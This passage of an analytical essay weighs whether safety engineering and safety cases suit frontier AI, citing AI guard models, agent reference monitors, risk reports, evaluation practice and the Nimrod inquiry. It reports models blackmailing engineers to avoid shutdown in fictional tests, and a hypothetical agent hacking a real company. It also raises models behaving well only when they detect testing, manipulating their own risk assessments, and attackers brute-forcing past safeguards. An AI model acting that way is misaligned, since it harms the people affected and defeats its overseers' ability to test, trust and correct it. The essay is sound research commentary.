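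Dobbe thinks this confuses safety with reliability. A face recognition system can work perfectly and still do great harm if people use it to persecute a group. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because crews get fresh measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. There is some evidence that analysing the wider system reveals more hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Jatho and colleagues applied STPA, the hazard analysis that Mylius used, to a system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. Jatho's team found social and technical hazards in both that nobody had recognised before.

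Dobbe concludes from the same reasoning that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that the logical choice for many safety-critical jobs is a simpler model built for the purpose. A hospital or a railway can follow that advice, but it is less useful to the developer of a public chatbot, whose users choose the setting themselves. The model's behaviour can still matter even though safety belongs to the whole system. The pilots in Dobbe's example can cope with a bad forecast partly because the forecasting model only produces forecasts.

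### Upstream and downstream

The York researchers McDermid, Jia and Habli look for a middle position in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). They use "downstream" for the traditional assessment of a system where people will use it, and "upstream" for AI companies' work on a model's general capabilities. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the setting matters. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it uses, while in a factory the most important protection may be a way to disable it before maintenance. One of the researchers had advised on an electric motor meant for various cars, some with a motor for each wheel and some with one on the rear axle. Analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual design.

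They still want upstream work to inform downstream work. The model's developer would describe the general ways the model goes wrong, and product engineers would work out what each means in their own setting. One such problem is distributional shift, where a model meets conditions unlike those in its training data. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, the engineers would ask whether there are new road signs, whether familiar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, so that the car can read them from the same distance.

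A modular safety case would connect the argument about the general-purpose model to arguments about the specialised model, the whole system and the ethics of using it. Existing regulators, such as Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, would judge uses in their fields, while a national AI regulator would deal with dangers that span several fields.

This seems more workable than telling AI companies to stop working on the model, because it gives them something definite to deliver. But it is still a proposal. McDermid and colleagues say that linking the two kinds of analysis is a research problem, and they do not work through a complete case.

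### When the guard is also a model

The system view is weakest on guards for general-purpose models. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that checking such a model's behavior is likely to involve more AI. A conventional program can check a schedule, but not whether an essay gives sound advice. They also note that when a user asks a model to rewrite a text, its guard may not be able to distinguish a non-native speaker polishing their own work from a plagiarist disguising someone else's. They conclude that general rules in such guards cannot provide assurance.

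An AI guard may also share the faults of the model it checks. McDermid and colleagues expect two models with the same training data to have similar limitations. They see the same danger when developers make a guard by fine-tuning the underlying model. Littlewood and Strigini found this problem with separately written programs, and it is worse here because the guard and the model have a common origin.

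In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards or diversity in any company's framework, but developers now increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Attackers still succeed at a high rate. This may be because the layers fail together or because each one is weak, and we can't tell which from the overall success rate.

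Guards are more promising for AI agents, because a program can check actions more easily than it can check advice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends a reference monitor, an independent mechanism that compares each action with an explicit policy before the agent carries it out. If the policy forbids payments to strangers, the monitor blocks them however an attacker words the request. Writing a policy that captures what the user intends remains an open problem. The paper also considers the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find and exploit weaknesses in whatever confines it.

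### The model's own conduct

Some hazards arise because a model works well. Bloomfield and Rushby's examples include help with biological weapons, campaigns to influence elections and the search for software vulnerabilities. They go further on human-level AI in their long report, where they call it "infeasible to guard these systems" and turn to alignment, which means making the systems' goals agree with ours. Four months later, they asked everyone to stop pursuing alignment.

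It therefore matters whether alignment training works outside the cases that developers train on, and that seems to depend on the kind of training. In earlier tests built on fictional dilemmas, some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on one such test fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

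The success with advice counts against the word "intractable", because the training changed behaviour that it had not directly targeted. But this success falls far short of the assurance that Bloomfield and Rushby ask for. By the 3/t rule, even 1,000 trials without misbehaviour would not rule out a failure rate as high as 0.3%.

An accident can have causes in both the system and the model. In a hypothetical case, testers ask an AI agent to practise hacking, leave it connected to the internet, and find that it has attacked a real company. A hazard analysis of the test might well have revealed the open connection, and cutting it would have protected the company whatever the model did.

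But the testers would need to look beyond the set-up to learn whether the agent would have attacked a target it knew to be real, and whether it might do the same in ordinary use. Many products need internet access, so their makers cannot simply disconnect them.

### How remote is human-level AI?

Bloomfield and Rushby base their priorities partly on a forecast. In October 2025 they judged the threats from human-level AI to be remote, because it needs "real intelligence" and current technology was a long way from providing it. In their long report they add that language models lack a model of the world to reason about, and that making them bigger may soon stop helping. They would rather prepare for "fairly good" AI, only a little more powerful than the systems of 2025, acting together with people.

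The forecast only weakly supports those priorities. In the June 2025 revision of the long report, Bloomfield and Rushby conceded that human-level AI might come soon and called the recent progress of fairly good AI remarkable. If human-level AI does come soon, the case for guards weakens too. A simple, well-understood guard may be able to contain a fairly good model, but if the model is much more capable than its guard, safety depends increasingly on how the model behaves.

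Bloomfield and Rushby also want to make the world outside the model more resilient, and that advice holds whether or not the forecast is right. For example, they suggest controlling access to the ingredients of biological and chemical weapons and developing antidotes. These measures would help no matter which model an attacker used, and a company can't achieve that by aligning its own model.

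## The view that the methods transfer badly or ask for the wrong thing

Bloomfield and Rushby disagree with the York researchers about where to apply safety engineering, but they all want AI developers to use it. Others doubt that it would help much. Some expect AI companies to write safety cases that hide more than they reveal, and some think a frontier model is too unlike an aircraft for the methods to transfer well. Safety cases also have a mixed record in the industries that have used them for decades.

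### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. His *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) argues that AI companies should publish their evidence about risk rather than an argument that they are safe. The risk report would cover a whole company rather than a single model, and would describe the company's safety incidents, any promises it had broken, what its staff think of the risks, and the dangers it lacks the evidence to rule out. Its writers would not have to say how high the risk is.

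Greenblatt's main worry is that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so. He expects this to be worse if the company would go ahead anyway, because a weak safety case would not stop it and managers would still want the case to look good. He also doubts that companies will write serious safety cases about the dangers that worry him most. That seems plausible for very capable models, because a company would have to show that the model is not scheming, or that it could do no serious harm if it were, and also that skilled state hackers could not steal it.

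Greenblatt sets out the main counterargument himself. If a company finds no evidence of danger because it did not look very hard, this may be taken as permission to go ahead in a risk report, but in a safety case it would mean the company had failed to show its model was safe. He agrees that the burden of proof should be on the developer. But he doubts that "they can't show it is safe" would move anyone to take strong action, and he thinks a focus on safety cases would make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. As a compromise, a risk report could include a safety case and criticism of it, and the company should admit when it can no longer make a good safety case.

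Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. Done properly, a safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, which is much of what he wants. This is a fair account of the ideal, but it does not refute Greenblatt's prediction about what companies will do under commercial pressure. But the same pressure would affect risk reports. A reader of the Redwood Research blog doubted that renaming the documents would make their writers say more about extreme dangers.

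Greenblatt relies on outsiders to counter that pressure. Reviewers with no financial ties to the company would check what it had removed from the public version of the report, ask for more information and publish their own view of the risk. Ideally, outsiders would write the report themselves, working inside the company with an employee's access but independent of its management. But he thinks staff might share less bad news with each other if an outsider could publish it.

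Independent reviewers would be just as useful for a safety case, and engineers have long insisted on them. The choice between the two documents matters more when evidence is missing, because a regulator who requires a safety case can then refuse permission. If nobody has the power to refuse, a safety case may produce the bias that Greenblatt fears without protecting the public.

### When one argument seems to be enough

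A company that needs only one convincing argument may also stop testing too soon. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should test for dangerous abilities in a version without safeguards and for refusals in the finished version, whatever the first test shows. They reject the view that a company can show either that its model lacks a dangerous ability or that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, "at which point testing can stop".

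Their experiment with four models from 2024 shows why. They measured the models' knowledge with questions about chemistry relevant to weapons. They also turned the questions into open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe, and counted how often each model helped with them.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it helped with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
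| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If a company regarded any score below 80% as harmless, all four models would pass. If it stopped there, it would never learn that GPT-4o helped with half of the dangerous requests. That may not matter much for GPT-4o, but it would for a more capable successor with the same safeguards. Bowen and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration, and they could not test versions without safeguards because the companies keep those private.

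Feakins and colleagues call this a straw man. They point out that the UK Ministry of Defence has detailed guidance on managing equipment through its whole life, and that engineers keep reassessing military hardware and software until it is retired. But Bowen and colleagues took only a definition of safety cases from the ministry, and they don't attribute the view they criticise to anyone in defence. Lifelong review also would not fully solve the problem, because a company could review the same single argument every year and never run the second test.

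Defence in depth is a better answer because it requires engineers to find out how well each layer works. They would test a model's refusals even if the model seemed to lack the dangerous ability, because they might have misjudged what it can do.

### How a frontier model differs from an aircraft

In the call for papers for IJCAI's *AISafety 2024* (2024), a workshop at a large AI conference, the organisers described the foundations of traditional safety engineering as "inadequate" for AI systems that interact more and more autonomously with people and the physical world. The steering committee included John McDermid of York and two founders of SAFECOMP's own AI workshop, Huascar Espinoza and Andreas Theodorou, so people inside the tradition share at least some of this concern. The organisers gave no detailed argument, and they wanted to combine safety engineering with AI research rather than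 abandon it.

A general-purpose model has no fixed setting, and it may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Engineers also have little accident history to learn from. After an air crash, investigators find the cause and other manufacturers can correct the same fault, but nobody has been able to do this for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

Deliberate attacks are harder to fit into the method. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards. Most users will never write one by accident, but an attacker whose program tries 300,000 different prompts at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse and share it. The failure rate therefore depends on how hard someone is trying to get past the safeguards, so a good record in ordinary use is weak evidence of how they will hold up under attack.

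Feakins and colleagues criticise another group's idea of a "national security safety case" because engineers have usually kept safety and security separate, and they cite research on the practical difficulties of moving from one to the other. But their own example of help with weapons also involves a hostile user, so the same difficulties apply to it. Defence in depth still helps, but a failure probability for a layer means little unless the safety case also states what kind of attacker it assumes.

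An AI model, unlike an aircraft engine, might also interfere with the evidence for its own safety case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, warns that AI systems might come to do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. If those systems were good at deception, they could manipulate the results.

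Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods may not work for frontier AI, and that mathematical proof will probably not be feasible for such complex networks. They expect other methods to carry over, such as hazard analysis and the hazard log, a running list of known hazards and the action each requires. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who would reject the whole tradition. But without the quantitative methods and proof, a safety case for a frontier model would support much weaker conclusions than one for an autopilot.

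### When the possible loss has no limit

Engineers calculate a risk by multiplying its probability by its severity. Feakins and colleagues note that this is a problem if a model has even a tiny chance of destroying humanity, because the severity "would appear to be infinite".

If the severity S is infinite, then the risk p × S is infinite for every probability p above zero. Chances of one in ten and one in a trillion count as equally bad, and a safeguard that makes the catastrophe a thousand times less likely does not reduce the calculated risk. Even cancelling the model leaves an infinite risk if there is any chance that something else will destroy humanity. A company therefore cannot use the calculation to decide whether to release a model or which of two safeguards to choose.

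Feakins and colleagues say that ALARP eases the problem, because it lets the risk owner stop when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. Suppose a safeguard costs C and lowers the probability of the catastrophe by d. Its benefit is d × S. If a cost counts as grossly excessive when it is more than k times the benefit, the owner may leave out the safeguard only if:

C > k × d × S

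If S is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite however small d is, so no finite cost is too high. ALARP alone does not solve the problem, because the company would have to adopt every safeguard that might help at all, including never releasing the model.

It works again if someone puts a finite value on the loss. In an invented example, 8 billion lives at £2 million each come to £16 quadrillion, and k is 10. A safeguard that lowers the probability by one in a million then has a benefit of £16 billion, so the company must adopt it unless it costs more than £160 billion. If the safeguard lowers the probability by only one in a billion, the limit falls to £160 million. The answer depends on these small changes in the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Counting future generations as well gives a far higher figure.

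A company can avoid the multiplication by setting a limit on the probability alone, as Clymer and colleagues suggest. Someone still has to choose the limit, and whoever accepts the remaining risk would accept it for everyone on Earth, which a manager at an AI company has no obvious right to do.

### Paper safety

Greenblatt's fears have already come true in an organisation with long experience of safety cases. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, summed up what had gone wrong with the aircraft's safety case.

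The original manufacturers had written the safety case for several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks were still open or without proper safeguards. These included the fatal risk, which was that fuel and hot pipes were close together in a compartment with no fire suppression system. The fire originated in design flaws about 30 years old, but Haddon-Cave called the safety case the best chance to find the danger.

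He described the result as "paper safety". He found that military safety cases tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. Greenblatt makes a very similar complaint. He recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short and up to date, and writing them in-house with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He still regarded the method as "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep it. His risk case was therefore a reformed safety case, and it departed less from the tradition than the York authors imply when they object to risk cases for AI.

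Some of this criticism came from York itself. Haddon-Cave agreed with McDermid and his colleague Tim Kelly that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and should show where more work is needed. In 2008, Kelly had listed seven traps for people who write safety cases. One is the "apologetic safety case", which explains away a flaw because a redesign would cost too much. An AI company that has just spent heavily on training a model would face the same temptation. Kelly also warned that projects often lack anyone with the skills to challenge the argument.

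The faults were not new, and they persist. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999 had already heard that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what people were doing. According to Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, safety cases for offshore installations are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. Inspectors also reach different conclusions about the same installation.

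Replying that these are bad safety cases is not enough, because experienced organisations have repeatedly produced bad ones and AI companies have much less practice. But inquiries begin with an accident, so they cannot show how many accidents safety cases have prevented. Buhl and colleagues found little evidence on whether safety cases work, and they add that such evidence is hard to produce. Serious accidents are rare, and an industry that adopts safety cases may change its rules, training and equipment at the same time. Neither the advocates nor the critics have a reliable estimate of the effect of safety cases.

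### From a promised pause to risk reports

Feakins and colleagues note that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had put safety cases into their safety frameworks. Anthropic has since moved towards risk reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A later version also required an "affirmative case" once a model crossed a certain threshold for doing AI research. This was close to a safety case, since Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

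On 10 February 2026, the company judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic (2026)). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument for safety at certain levels of capability, but it no longer promises to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do. It reasons that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It does commit to delaying development and deployment if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it has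 a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone.

This supports Greenblatt's doubt that a company would stop just because it could not make a good safety case. It also supports the counterargument about the burden of proof, since the company weakened its duty to stop when it changed what it had to show. An aircraft maker is in a different position, because a regulator holds its competitors to the same rules. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

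Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Much of it would be familiar to a safety engineer, including the threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and the reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must approve each report, so named people accept the risk. Anthropic also promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, which should reduce the bias that worries Greenblatt.

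Independent review is less certain, because Anthropic must get an outside review only if two conditions are met. The report must cover a model that the company considers able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and the public version must leave out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders decide whether the first condition is met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can declare that the second is met and can ask for a review at any other time.

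The rules for the reviewers are fairly strict. They may have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete report, and they can publish their disagreements with its reasoning. That goes further than the audits Cullen heard about. But a separate yearly review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, so it could repeat the old mistake of checking only the paperwork. Under the policy, Anthropic makes the final decision on a release, and no outside reviewer can block it.
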